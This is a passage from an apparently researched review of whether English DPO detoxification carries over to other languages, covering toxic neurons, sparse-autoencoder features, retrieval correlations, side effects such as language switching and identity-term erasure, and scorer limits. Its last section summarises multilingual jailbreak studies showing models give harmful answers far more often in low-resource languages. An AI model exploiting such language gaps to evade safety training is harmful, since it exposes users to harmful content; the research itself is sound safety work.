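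Tiny weight changes can add up to a shift of that size. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, and with GELU an inactive neuron has a small negative activation instead of zero. Suppose each of the 4,096 neurons in one layer has an activation of −0.1, and training moves each value vector by 0.001 towards hostility. The negative activations reverse these changes, so together they move the stream by 4,096 × (−0.1) × 0.001 ≈ −0.41, away from hostility. Lee and colleagues found that, in the layers just before a toxic neuron, most value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the stream's shift. They suspect DPO spreads its changes so thinly because it penalises drifting far from the reference model.

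So even in the original account, DPO makes small changes all over the network. The dispute is whether these changes reduce toxicity mainly by shifting the stream so that it activates the toxic neurons less. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Andrew Lee, who was first author on the earlier study, tested this in four models. Yang and colleagues trained each model with DPO on the same English pairs. Then, in the original model, they fixed the 256 most toxic neurons at their average activations from the DPO version, leaving the weights unchanged. If DPO worked mainly through those neurons, this should have produced most of the reduction.

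| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | With 256 toxic neurons fixed | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (355M) | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The shares were even smaller when Yang and colleagues counted only neurons whose ten most promoted tokens included a toxic word. This left 3 to 59 neurons per model, which accounted for 0.4% to 19.7% of the reduction.

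This is a better test than adding an offset because it uses the activations that DPO produces. It is strong evidence that, at least in these models, DPO doesn't work mainly by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons. GPT-2, the only model in the original study, was the most favourable case, possibly because the rejected texts came from GPT-2, steered along its own toxicity direction.

Most of the reduction came from small shifts across the whole network. The average change in activation ranged from 0.7% in Llama 3.1 to 16.7% in Mistral. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the residual stream away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, so the reduction was a net effect. Among the neurons that helped, DPO lowered the activations of those whose value vectors point towards toxicity and raised the activations of those whose value vectors point away from it. Yang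 and colleagues divide each kind by whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO, which gives four groups.

Fixing all four groups of neurons at their post-DPO activations lowered toxicity to 0.278 in Llama 3.1 and 0.260 in Gemma 2, close to DPO's own results. In the other two models, toxicity fell well below DPO's results. A reduction is unsurprising, since the groups contain more than half of all neurons and Yang and colleagues picked them because they had moved away from toxicity.

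A second experiment is more convincing because it doesn't use activations from the DPO models. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by only 1% each, in a direction that depended on whether the neuron's value vector pointed towards toxicity or away from it. This detoxified all four models at least as well as DPO, so small changes to many neurons are evidently enough. However, the edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences became somewhat less like the real ones.

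Yang and colleagues didn't test other languages, and their figures of 2.5% to 24% aren't estimates for mGPT. mGPT has 24 layers and uses GELU, as GPT-2 medium does, so its figure could be nearer the top of that range. But Li and colleagues list only 36 neurons, not 256, so those neurons probably account for less than half of DPO's effect in mGPT. Fixing them at their post-DPO activations and measuring toxicity in each language would test this.

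### A shared direction instead of a few neurons

If DPO works through small changes across the network, it may reach other languages because toxic text in different languages lies in roughly the same direction in the residual stream. The effect wouldn't have to depend on a few multilingual neurons. In the two-number example, anything that lowers the hostility number makes both "idiot" and "idiota" less likely, whether the change comes from one neuron or 100,000. On this view, the search found the 36 neurons because they write strongly in the shared direction, but thousands of others write in it weakly.

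Transfer could then be almost automatic. If DPO shifts the stream by about the same amount whatever the prompt, the shift will also occur for Korean prompts. Korean insults will then become less likely, as long as they lie in the direction DPO shifts the stream away from. Lee and colleagues saw a consistent shift across English prompts. Li and colleagues measured how active the toxic neurons were in 17 languages but didn't report the shift, so this explanation remains a conjecture for mGPT.

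A broad shift might also explain why models trained with DPO tend to treat an abusive prompt as a quotation. Less active slur neurons would remove the slurs, but it is less clear why they would produce reported speech. However, models may just tend to write reported speech once open abuse becomes unlikely.

Language models probably represent toxicity along several directions rather than one. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) took a toxic direction from layer 14 and pushed average activations from harmless Wikipedia sentences along it in layers 1 and 24. The activations then promoted toxic tokens instead of harmless ones. The paper concludes that all layers share a toxic subspace, a space spanned by several directions. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) also finds several distinct toxic directions in GPT-2 that recur across layers. When Yang and colleagues split GPT-2's toxicity into three directions,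 they found that a single neuron could point towards toxicity in one of them and away from it in another.

These results are about layers, not languages. But if sexual content and political abuse have different directions, English training could carry over well for one and badly for the other, and an average toxicity score would hide the difference.

### Do languages share toxicity features?

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns, so counting neurons is a crude way to find out what languages share. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a second network that rebuilds the residual stream x from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

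h = f(Wₑx + bₑ), x̂ = W_d h + b_d

Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of h at zero. Each entry of h is a feature, and the matching column of W_d is its direction in the stream. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes SAEs for the team's 1.7B model, whose stream has 2,048 numbers. These SAEs have about 32,000 features per layer, of which only 50 or 100 can be active at once.

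There is good evidence that some features influence toxic writing in English. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) fed a string of profane and insulting terms to SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B and picked out the features that responded. Setting these features to zero lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Subtracting a feature's direction from the residual stream reduced toxicity more. At the highest strengths, it brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero, but almost all of the text was incoherent. Gemma's text stayed fluent.

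*Qwen-Scope* tests whether such features carry over to other languages, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and labelled texts in 13 languages. For each language, the Qwen team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and scored every feature by how much more often it was active on the toxic ones. A feature active on 80% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones would score 0.75. They used the top few features as a detector, classifying a new text as toxic if any of them was active.

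In English, the detector reached an F1 score above 0.90. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed toxic texts and false alarms. Half the texts in this test set were toxic, so calling everything toxic would score 0.67. The features found in English also worked well on Russian and French texts, but much less well on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic. The lists of top features overlapped most between European languages and in the middle layers. Transfer was better in the 8B model than in the 1.7B model.

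Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B. They trained toxicity classifiers on all of the model's SAE features. Those trained on English scored 15% to 20% lower in other languages than those trained on the languages themselves. They also compared each language's 20 most useful features. Two languages often shared only about two to eight of them, or 6% to 26% of the distinct features in their combined lists. Even so, the English classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on Russian.

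Low overlap may not mean that languages represent toxicity separately, because these comparisons count two features as different even if their directions are almost the same. If an SAE had one feature for English insults and another for Russian insults, pointing nearly the same way, the overlap would be zero, but pushing against the English feature would also suppress Russian insults. The SAE's training data matter too. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent links between languages weakly or lose them, so an SAE trained mostly on English could make a model look less multilingual than it is.

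The SAE results fit best with the idea that languages share part of their representation of toxicity. If they shared all of it, English features should have worked about as well in Amharic as in French, provided the model understood both. If they shared none of it, English features shouldn't have worked in French or Russian at all.

These results also concern how models recognise toxic text, while DPO changes what a model writes. In the neuron account, they are more relevant to the key vectors than to the value vectors. A model might recognise an Arabic insult using features specific to Arabic but produce one using a direction that Arabic shares with English. English DPO would then work better in Arabic than these detectors do. Researchers could test this by subtracting features found in English while a model writes Arabic or Amharic, as Goyal and colleagues did in a similar test on English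 alone.

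## Which languages benefit most?

The averages in the two main studies combine very different results across languages. In mGPT, English DPO cut EMT by the largest percentages in seven Romance and Germanic languages: Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, French, German, Dutch and Swedish. The smallest cuts were in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Chinese, Japanese, Indonesian, Polish and Russian were in between.

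Li and colleagues give two reasons why some languages gained more than others. The languages that gained most share an alphabet, many related words and, broadly, word order with English. The four that gained least had less text in mGPT's pre-training data than any of the other 13 languages.

Czech is the most informative of the four because, like English, it is an Indo-European language written in the Latin alphabet. Polish shares both traits and is closely related to Czech, but mGPT was trained on more Polish text, and toxicity fell further in Polish. Toxicity also fell further in Chinese and Japanese than in Czech, although neither is related to English. This suggests that the amount of training text matters more than language family or script, but a handful of comparisons can't establish it.

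### Matching prompts with their translations

Li and colleagues think both reasons work through a third factor, how closely the model's internal representation of a language matches its representation of English. They estimate this with bilingual sentence retrieval.

1. Take 200 toxic prompts from RTP-LX that exist in both Korean and English.
2. Run all of them through mGPT and record a vector for each prompt at each layer.
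3. At one layer, take a Korean prompt and find the English prompt with the most similar vector. The match is correct if that English prompt is its translation.
4. Repeat this for all 200 Korean prompts. The share of correct matches is the layer's retrieval accuracy.
5. Average the accuracy over all the layers.

If 180 matches were correct at one layer and 60 at another, the accuracies would be 90% and 30%, averaging 60%. Random guessing would give 0.5%.

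Retrieval accuracy should predict how well English detoxification transfers to another language, because the toxic neurons can respond to a hostile prompt in both Korean and English only if the two versions produce similar residual streams.

But retrieval measures this only indirectly. All 200 prompts are toxic, so matching a prompt to its translation depends mostly on other parts of its meaning, such as the topic or the target of the insult. A model could do badly at retrieval in Korean and still represent toxicity much as it does in English. A more direct test would compare how strongly each prompt and its translation activate the toxic neurons.

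The method is appealing because it needs translated prompts but no toxicity scorer. If it worked well, developers could use it to predict detoxification in languages such as Yoruba, which Perspective API can't score.

### How reliable is the correlation?

In mGPT, retrieval accuracy and the percentage fall in EMT had a Pearson correlation of r = 0.73, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Retrieval accuracy accounts for roughly half of the variation between languages in how much EMT fell (r² ≈ 0.54). Predicting each language's reduction from its retrieval accuracy would typically give errors about a third smaller than assuming the average reduction for every language.

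With so few languages, the true correlation could be much weaker or stronger. An approximate 95% interval comes from converting r to a quantity whose sampling error is close to normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.732/0.268) ≈ 0.933

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.267 for n = 17 languages. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range for z of 0.409 to 1.457, which converts back to a correlation between 0.39 and 0.90.

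The sample may be 16 languages rather than 17, because Li and colleagues don't say whether they included English. English would be an odd choice, since every prompt would match itself and retrieval accuracy would be 100%. They probably left it out, because it isn't among the seven languages they name in the cluster with the highest accuracy. With 16 languages, the interval is 0.37 to 0.90, almost the same as with 17. If they did include English, that one extreme point may have raised the correlation.

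A bigger problem is that some of the languages are closely related. The formula treats each language as independent evidence, but Spanish and Portuguese are so alike that Portuguese adds little to what Spanish already shows. If the 17 languages provided only as much evidence as eight independent ones, the interval would run from 0.06 to 0.95.

Li and colleagues found positive correlations in three other models as well. The intervals below use the same formula and assume 17 languages.

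| Model | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 0.73 | 0.39 to 0.90 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 0.59 | 0.15 to 0.83 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 0.66 | 0.26 to 0.87 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.78 | 0.48 to 0.92 |

These results make it unlikely that the link is a quirk of mGPT. But the four models don't confirm it independently, because they all used the same English training data and the same test prompts in the same languages. Any peculiarity of the translations or of Perspective would affect all four.

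Some of the differences between languages may come from Perspective's scoring, which could distort their ranking. Suppose EMT falls from 0.50 to 0.15 in one language, a reduction of 70%. If Perspective scored every text in another language 0.10 too high, the same improvement would appear as a fall from 0.60 to 0.25, or 58%.

### Do the predictors work in newer models?

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested a wider set of predictors on the four instruction-tuned models they had detoxified and on the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They compared each language with English in five ways:

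- language family
- geography
- syntax
- subword overlap, which is the number of tokens that appear in both languages' versions of a parallel text, divided by the number that appear in either
- sentence similarity inside the model, averaged over its layers

The sixth predictor was the language's share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Common Crawl stands in for the models' pre-training data, which most developers don't disclose.

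The table gives each predictor's Spearman correlation with the change in toxicity. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it doesn't require a straight-line relationship.

| Predictor | Aya 23 | Aya Expanse | Gemma 2 IT | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Gemma 2 base | Llama 3.1 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.12 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| Geography | −0.29 | 0.06 | −0.14 | −0.36 | −0.46 | 0.15 |
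| Syntax | −0.01 | 0.13 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.57 | −0.09 |
| Subword overlap | −0.35 | 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.29 | −0.59 | 0.14 |
| Sentence similarity | −0.28 | 0.47 | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.67 | 0.08 |
| Common Crawl share | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.44 |

A negative correlation here means that the predictor works as expected. Neplenbroek and colleagues subtract toxicity before training from toxicity after it, so a reduction is a negative change. If EMT fell from 0.55 to 0.30 in French and from 0.50 to 0.40 in Hindi, the changes would be −0.25 and −0.10. French has more text and the more negative change, so the correlation is negative. Li and colleagues correlated retrieval with the size of the fall, so their correlation is positive.

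None of the three typological predictors (family, geography and syntax) had a significant correlation in any model. Sentence similarity had one only in the two versions of Gemma 2. In Aya Expanse, by contrast, languages more similar to English on this measure tended to gain less. A language's share of Common Crawl was the most consistent predictor. Neplenbroek and colleagues call its correlations moderate and significant in every model except the two Aya models. They report that these significant correlations range from −0.6 to −0.4, although their table has −0.30 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2.

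The claims of significance are doubtful. Neplenbroek and colleagues use a 1% threshold, and with one data point for each of the 16 non-English languages, a correlation would have to be stronger than about ±0.62 to pass. Only the correlation of −0.67 for sentence similarity in base Gemma 2 is that strong. Either the tests used several data points per language, which wouldn't be independent, or there is a mistake. The better argument for Common Crawl is that its correlation is −0.30 or stronger, in the expected direction, in all four models outside the Aya family.

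Common Crawl may not represent the Aya models' training data well. Their 23 training languages include every language in this test except Swedish. But a language's share of the Aya Collection, which was part of their training data, didn't predict detoxification either (−0.10 for Aya 23 and 0.08 for Aya Expanse). Deliberate multilingual training may have evened out the differences between languages that the other predictors capture.

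Dutch doesn't fit either account well. It was in mGPT's best group, yet it gained little on average in the newer models. Neplenbroek and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little Dutch, but Swedish, which has less text on the web, did better.

The weak results for sentence similarity are compatible with the retrieval finding because the two studies measured different things. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each sentence and its translation, while retrieval depends on whether the translation is closer than the alternatives. If a Korean prompt has a similarity of 0.90 with its English translation but 0.92 with an unrelated English prompt, retrieval fails despite the high similarity. With similarities of 0.40 and 0.30, it succeeds. The studies also used different models, and Li and colleagues report the fall in toxicity as a percentage, while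 Neplenbroek and colleagues report an absolute change. Computing retrieval accuracy for the newer models would show whether the choice of measure explains the disagreement.

### Why it is hard to separate data from alignment

In base Gemma 2, all six predictors point in the same direction, as we would expect if they overlapped heavily. A model trained on more French text represents French better, and a better representation of French is likely to align more closely with the model's representation of English. Many of the languages with the most training text are also European languages that share English's alphabet and much of its vocabulary.

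Research on refusal shows the same overlap. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) identifies the neurons involved in refusing harmful requests in each language and finds that high-resource languages share more of them. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the way models represent harm in English, though the paper presents this evidence as correlational. A further complication is that languages with little pre-training text usually have little safety data too, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

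Statistics can't separate these factors with so few languages. Suppose that alignment correlates with the fall in toxicity at 0.73, the amount of text correlates with it at 0.65, and alignment and text correlate with each other at 0.80. Only the first number is real. The correlation between alignment and detoxification, after allowing for the amount of text, would be

(0.73 − 0.80 × 0.65) / √[(1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.65²)] ≈ 0.46

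With 17 languages, its 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.78, so alignment could account for most of the effect or none of it.

Results from BLOOM suggest that the amount of pre-training text in a language isn't the only factor. BLOOM's developers included Arabic, Chinese and Hindi among its pre-training languages, but not German, Dutch or Swedish. Li and colleagues nevertheless report that Romance and Germanic languages again had the best retrieval and the largest falls in toxicity, while languages in other scripts ranked lowest. Resemblance to English may partly make up for missing text, perhaps because what a model learns about English words also helps it process related words in other languages. BLOOM was also probably trained on a little German, since some gets into any large web collection.

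### An experiment that could separate them

An experiment would have to change alignment while holding the amount of text constant. Researchers could take two copies of mGPT and a set of harmless Korean sentences with English translations. They would train the first copy to give each Korean sentence a vector close to that of its translation. The second copy would see the same sentences with the pairs shuffled, so that training couldn't teach it which sentences mean the same thing. Both copies would then go through the same English DPO.

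If toxicity in Korean fell further in the first copy, better alignment would be the likely cause, because both copies were trained on the same Korean text. If it fell equally in both, this kind of alignment would not be limiting transfer. A third copy, trained on much more Korean text but no translations, would test the effect of data. If that copy improved only when its retrieval accuracy rose, the extra text would probably be helping by improving alignment.

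The sentences would have to be harmless so that the training didn't teach safety in Korean directly. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) changes the alignment between languages without new pre-training, but it can't settle the question because it doesn't use harmless sentences. It pulls the activations of other languages towards English using 802 English jailbreak prompts with safe answers, and their translations into languages such as Chinese, Bengali and Thai. Any improvement in Bengali could come from closer alignment with English or from the safe answers in Bengali.

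A team could realistically repeat the comparison for Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech with several random seeds, at least with a small model. Li and colleagues needed less than 12 hours for each DPO run on mGPT.

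## What do the other languages lose?

English detoxification can make a model less toxic in German but also worse at German. In an example from Neplenbroek and colleagues, Llama 3.1 continued a German prompt with abuse before English detoxification. Afterward, its continuation was harmless but no longer in German.

To see how common such losses are, they tested each model in up to 20 languages on four abilities.

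- Language consistency is the share of continuations written entirely in the language of the prompt. The prompts are everyday sentences such as "The door was already open", about 1,000 per language, and the model adds up to 100 tokens to each. A single stray English sentence makes the whole continuation count as a failure.
- Fluency is how predictable the text is to a second multilingual model, mT5-XL. The measure is perplexity, e^(−average log-probability per token), so a text has a perplexity of 20 if mT5-XL gives its tokens a typical probability of one in 20. Lower is more fluent.
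- Diversity is the proportion of distinct words in the continuation that don't appear in the prompt.
- Question answering is accuracy on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions translated into many languages.

The fluency and diversity scores cover only continuations in the right language, so a model could keep good Korean fluency scores while writing much less Korean.

The models had problems before any detoxification. These are their starting scores, averaged over the non-English languages.

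| Model | Language consistency | Perplexity | Diversity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 72.3% | 33.0 | 22.1% | 47.8% |
| Aya Expanse | 75.3% | 49.6 | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 IT (9B) | 82.7% | 65.5 | 60.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.8% | 29.2 | 30.5% | 56.0% |

Neplenbroek and colleagues chart the changes after training without printing exact values, but they describe the main ones.

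| Ability | After SFT (either dataset) | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Language consistency | Fell | Fell in Llama 3.1, held up in both Aya models |
| Fluency | Rose | Fell in both Aya models and gradually in Llama 3.1 |
| Diversity | Fell | Rose |
| Question answering | Fell | Fell very slightly in Llama 3.1 |

SFT made the models worse on almost every measure, and it also made them more toxic. Its one gain, in fluency, may not be real, because SFT made the text less diverse, and repetitive text is easy to predict.

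The losses from DPO were clearest in the two Aya models and Llama 3.1, which were also the models it detoxified most. That looks like a trade-off, though four models are too few to establish one. Of these losses, only language switching is specific to other languages, since DPO made the instruction-tuned models less fluent in English too.

### Did the toxicity just move into English?

Harmless English answers to German prompts don't count towards the German toxicity score, because Neplenbroek and colleagues leave out continuations in the wrong language.

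That filter creates a smaller problem, because expected maximum toxicity tends to fall when fewer continuations are scored. If each continuation had a 2% chance of being toxic, toxicity probability would be about 40% with 25 German continuations but only 26% if ten of them switched to English and were filtered out, even though the model's German was just as toxic. Llama 3.1 did switch more often after DPO, so the filtered score may exaggerate its improvement. Scoring all 25 continuations avoids this and still gives a drop of 33%, but it counts a switch into harmless English as progress.

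DPO cut the Aya models' toxicity by about 40% without lowering their language consistency, so switching languages is unlikely to explain the drop. However, the consistency test used harmless sentences, and the models might behave differently after hostile ones.

Switching to English doesn't reliably make text harmless. SFT lowered language consistency, yet toxicity rose. The models were also more toxic in English to begin with. Aya 23 had an EMT of 0.742 in English and 0.541 in the other languages, although Perspective's scale may differ between languages. Given an Italian prompt containing a threat to kill Jews, Gemma 2 repeated the threat in English after SFT on reader comments. After DPO, it continued in Italian with a headline about antisemitic threats.

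### Why do the studies disagree about diversity?

Li and colleagues also measured fluency with mT5-XL, but on continuations of the toxic prompts. They define diversity as the proportion of distinct words, word pairs or word triples in the continuations of each prompt. The table shows the proportions for words and word pairs.

| Model | Perplexity | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
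| mGPT (1.3B) | 18.74 → 23.68 | 0.520 → 0.487 | 0.825 → 0.807 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 18.56 → 25.38 | 0.518 → 0.522 | 0.816 → 0.819 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 19.07 → 21.59 | 0.513 → 0.520 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 14.31 → 17.01 | 0.569 → 0.530 | 0.801 → 0.756 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.27 → 19.93 | 0.527 → 0.475 | 0.803 → 0.743 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 15.84 → 18.32 | 0.509 → 0.428 | 0.781 → 0.660 |

Perplexity rose in all six models, by 13% to 37%. Li and colleagues suggest that this need not mean the writing got worse. More abuse is the most natural continuation of an abusive prompt, so a model that changes the tone will write less predictable text even if its grammar is perfect. This probably explains part of the rise, but Neplenbroek and colleagues used harmless prompts and still found a loss of fluency in the Aya models. Li and colleagues also point out that mGPT's perplexity scores before and after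 DPO largely overlap. Many continuations were evidently as fluent as before, though the typical one was less fluent.

The studies agree on fluency but not on diversity. Li and colleagues found that diversity fell in three of the four larger models, while Neplenbroek and colleagues found that it rose. The choice of models can't fully explain this disagreement, because both teams tested Aya 23, which had the largest fall in diversity in the first study and a rise in the second.

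The two definitions can give opposite results. Suppose that before tuning, a model given the prompt "The door was already open" repeats it word for word. All five words of the continuation are distinct, so it scores 100% on Li and colleagues' measure, but it scores zero on the other because every word was in the prompt. If the tuned model instead writes "she went in and she went up", five of the seven words are distinct and none come from the prompt. Both measures then give 71%, which is a fall on Li and colleagues' measure and a rise on the other.

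The prompts probably also matter. A model that treats every abusive prompt as a quotation will often reuse phrases from news reports, such as "he said, according to the police". That would reduce variety on toxic prompts but needn't reduce it on harmless ones, such as a sentence about a door. The first study also allowed Aya 23 more training, and its continuations were shorter. Computing both measures on the same continuations would show how much of the difference in results comes from their definitions.

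Models seem to keep their knowledge through DPO better than their style. Li and colleagues tested BLOOM-7.1B in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese on school science questions (ARC), choosing the likeliest ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and exam questions (MMLU). Ten of the 12 scores rose slightly and none changed by more than 0.7 points. But BLOOM scored only 27% to 29% on MMLU, where random answers would get 25%, so those scores had little room to fall. It also lost the least fluency of the six models. Llama 3.1 is better evidence, because it started at 56% and fell very slightly.

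### What do the toxicity scores miss?

The safety gains are also uncertain, because the scorer used to measure them misses some kinds of harm. In their 2026 survey, Dan and colleagues argue that toxicity depends on culture and that safety training based on English norms can misjudge both offensive and acceptable speech elsewhere. They mention languages with elaborate politeness systems. A Korean speaker, for example, can insult an older stranger just by using too familiar a verb ending. English preference pairs can't include that insult, so a model could keep producing it while its score for slurs improved.

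Perspective also scores each text without the surrounding conversation, and Hartmann and colleagues report that it systematically misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge. This is a particular problem for DPO, which may remove slurs but leave the hostility. One English prompt in Neplenbroek and colleagues' test was the start of an abusive letter to Jews. The DPO version of Llama 3.1 continued the letter without slurs, but the continuation accused Jews of stealing the writers' heritage and promised to take it back. A reader who saw only the continuation couldn't tell whom it was attacking.

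Perspective may also flag harmless text as toxic. *Aya Model* (2024) reports toxicity scores for harmless English prompts translated into 14 languages. About 5% more of the prompts counted as toxic in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other ten. Either the translations added toxicity or Perspective treats these languages differently. The Hindi insult that scored 0.10 makes the second explanation plausible, which would mean that Perspective can miss real abuse in Hindi while flagging harmless text.

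False alarms matter more as models become less toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate text from an English model before and after detoxification. The raters found the model less toxic afterwards, but after the strongest measures they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Some of the toxicity measured in mGPT after DPO may therefore also be false alarms, and lowering the score further might not make the model safer.

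Welbl and colleagues also found that 20 tokens can be too little text to judge, and that cutting a text off mid-word can leave a fragment that looks like a swear word. Human and automatic ratings agreed better on longer texts. A 20-token limit could affect languages unequally, because many tokenizers split Hindi or Korean into more pieces than English, so 20 tokens contain fewer words.

In languages that Perspective doesn't support, researchers can measure some of the harm detoxification does, but not whether it reduces toxicity. Neplenbroek and colleagues, for example, could test language consistency in Catalan, Maltese and Turkish, but not toxicity. More languages will probably be in this position once Perspective closes. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts, but researchers can't use the archive to score a new model's output. Detoxify, which they call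 the most used open alternative, covers seven languages.

Better prompts would help with part of the problem. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* has 425,000 prompts taken from web text in 17 languages, so they are less tied to American topics than translated prompts. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not use it because they lacked the computing power.

### Dialects and identity terms

Detoxification can also remove things that people want to keep. Dan and colleagues cite evidence of this from English. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured how well the model could still predict harmless tweets. With PPLM, which here steered the model away from toxicity, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on tweets in white-aligned English, the comparison variety, and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority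 identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Detoxification also made models worse at handling African-American English. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on this dialect as on white-aligned English. When Xu and colleagues increased the strength of another method, GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. Human raters also found that all the detoxified models tended to change the subject when given a prompt in African-American English.

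Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels in toxicity datasets. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of those groups appear unusually often in toxic text. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues saw this effect in their most heavily filtered model, where 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay".

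Neither team studied DPO or languages other than English, but there are two reasons to suspect that English DPO has the same problem. First, DPO's rejected examples also came from PPLM, this time used to steer text towards toxicity. If PPLM's probe linked "gay" with toxicity, the word will appear too often in the rejected texts, and DPO will teach the model to avoid it. Second, one of mGPT's 36 toxic neurons promotes "gay" and "lesbian" along with "porn", "rape" and words for sex in several languages, so the loss could spread across languages in the same way as the benefit.

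This would count as success on a toxicity benchmark. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, so a model that stopped mentioning gay people could get a better score. Neither main study checked for this in other languages. Researchers could check by repeating Xu and colleagues' test on harmless sentences about different groups in each language, before and after English DPO.

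### Should developers tune in each language?

Languages with less training data tend to gain less from English tuning. Dan and colleagues also expect detoxification to make text in those languages more generic, formal or English-like, because the model represents them less well. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend detoxifying a model in the languages people will use, especially those with little training data. Preference pairs in Korean, for example, could include Korean insults, and the preferred answers would also show the model harmless Korean.

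All of Neplenbroek and colleagues' training data were in English, so their experiments show the drawbacks of English tuning but not whether tuning in other languages would avoid them. Training on translated English pairs might keep a model writing in Korean, but it would still teach the model an American idea of what is offensive. To get local norms, developers would have to pay native speakers to write and judge examples, and allow for disagreement among them.

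The argument for accepting these losses is that English tuning takes little compute and the data already exist. One DPO run on an 8B model took Neplenbroek and colleagues about 12 hours on a single GPU. For many languages, the realistic alternative is no detoxification. Some of the losses are also easy to manage. A program can detect an answer in the wrong language and prompt the model again, but it is much harder to notice that a model has stopped using a dialect or mentioning a minority.

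Whether English DPO is worth its side effects depends on the model. For the Aya models, a large drop in toxicity seems worth some loss of fluency. The trade is less attractive for Llama 3.1, whose users may get output in the wrong language after a harmless sentence. A developer could run English DPO first, then test language consistency and the treatment of identity terms in each language, and pay for native-speaker data where those tests go badly or no reliable toxicity scorer exists.

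## Does training to refuse harmful requests carry over too?

Early studies found that refusals learned mainly in English were much weaker in low-resource languages. Deng et al. (2024), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, reported that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in those languages as in high-resource ones. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, found an even wider gap when they gave GPT-4 the same harmful requests in 18 languages. At most 2% of its relevant answers were harmful in the nine high-resource languages, compared with between 25% and 38% in the nine low-resource ones, which included Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) compared four models and concluded that English safety training generalizes to some extent, but developers still need to work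 on other languages directly.

These tests used finished products whose developers had said little about their safety data. The gap could have come from English-only safety data, a shortage of pre-training text or bad translations of the requests. Training experiments can separate these causes better.

### Safety training on Llama 2

Shen and colleagues translated an English dataset of human preferences into nine other languages and trained the 7B version of Llama 2 on all ten together, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table shows the share of relevant answers that were harmful, averaged over five high-resource languages (including English) and five low-resource ones.

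| Model | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After SFT in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After SFT and RLHF in ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own Llama 2 Chat | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Safety training opened a gap between high-resource and low-resource languages where there had been almost none, even though the low-resource languages had their own translated data. (The paper overstates the falls for high-resource languages by three points because it subtracts from the low-resource starting figure.) When Shen and colleagues ran SFT on one language at a time, training on a high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, and training on a low-resource language helped in neither group.

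A lack of Hausa safety data can't be the whole problem, since Llama 2 learned little when trained on such data. Shen and colleagues blame the small amount of pre-training text in low-resource languages. That fits the detoxification results, where languages with less text also tended to gain less.

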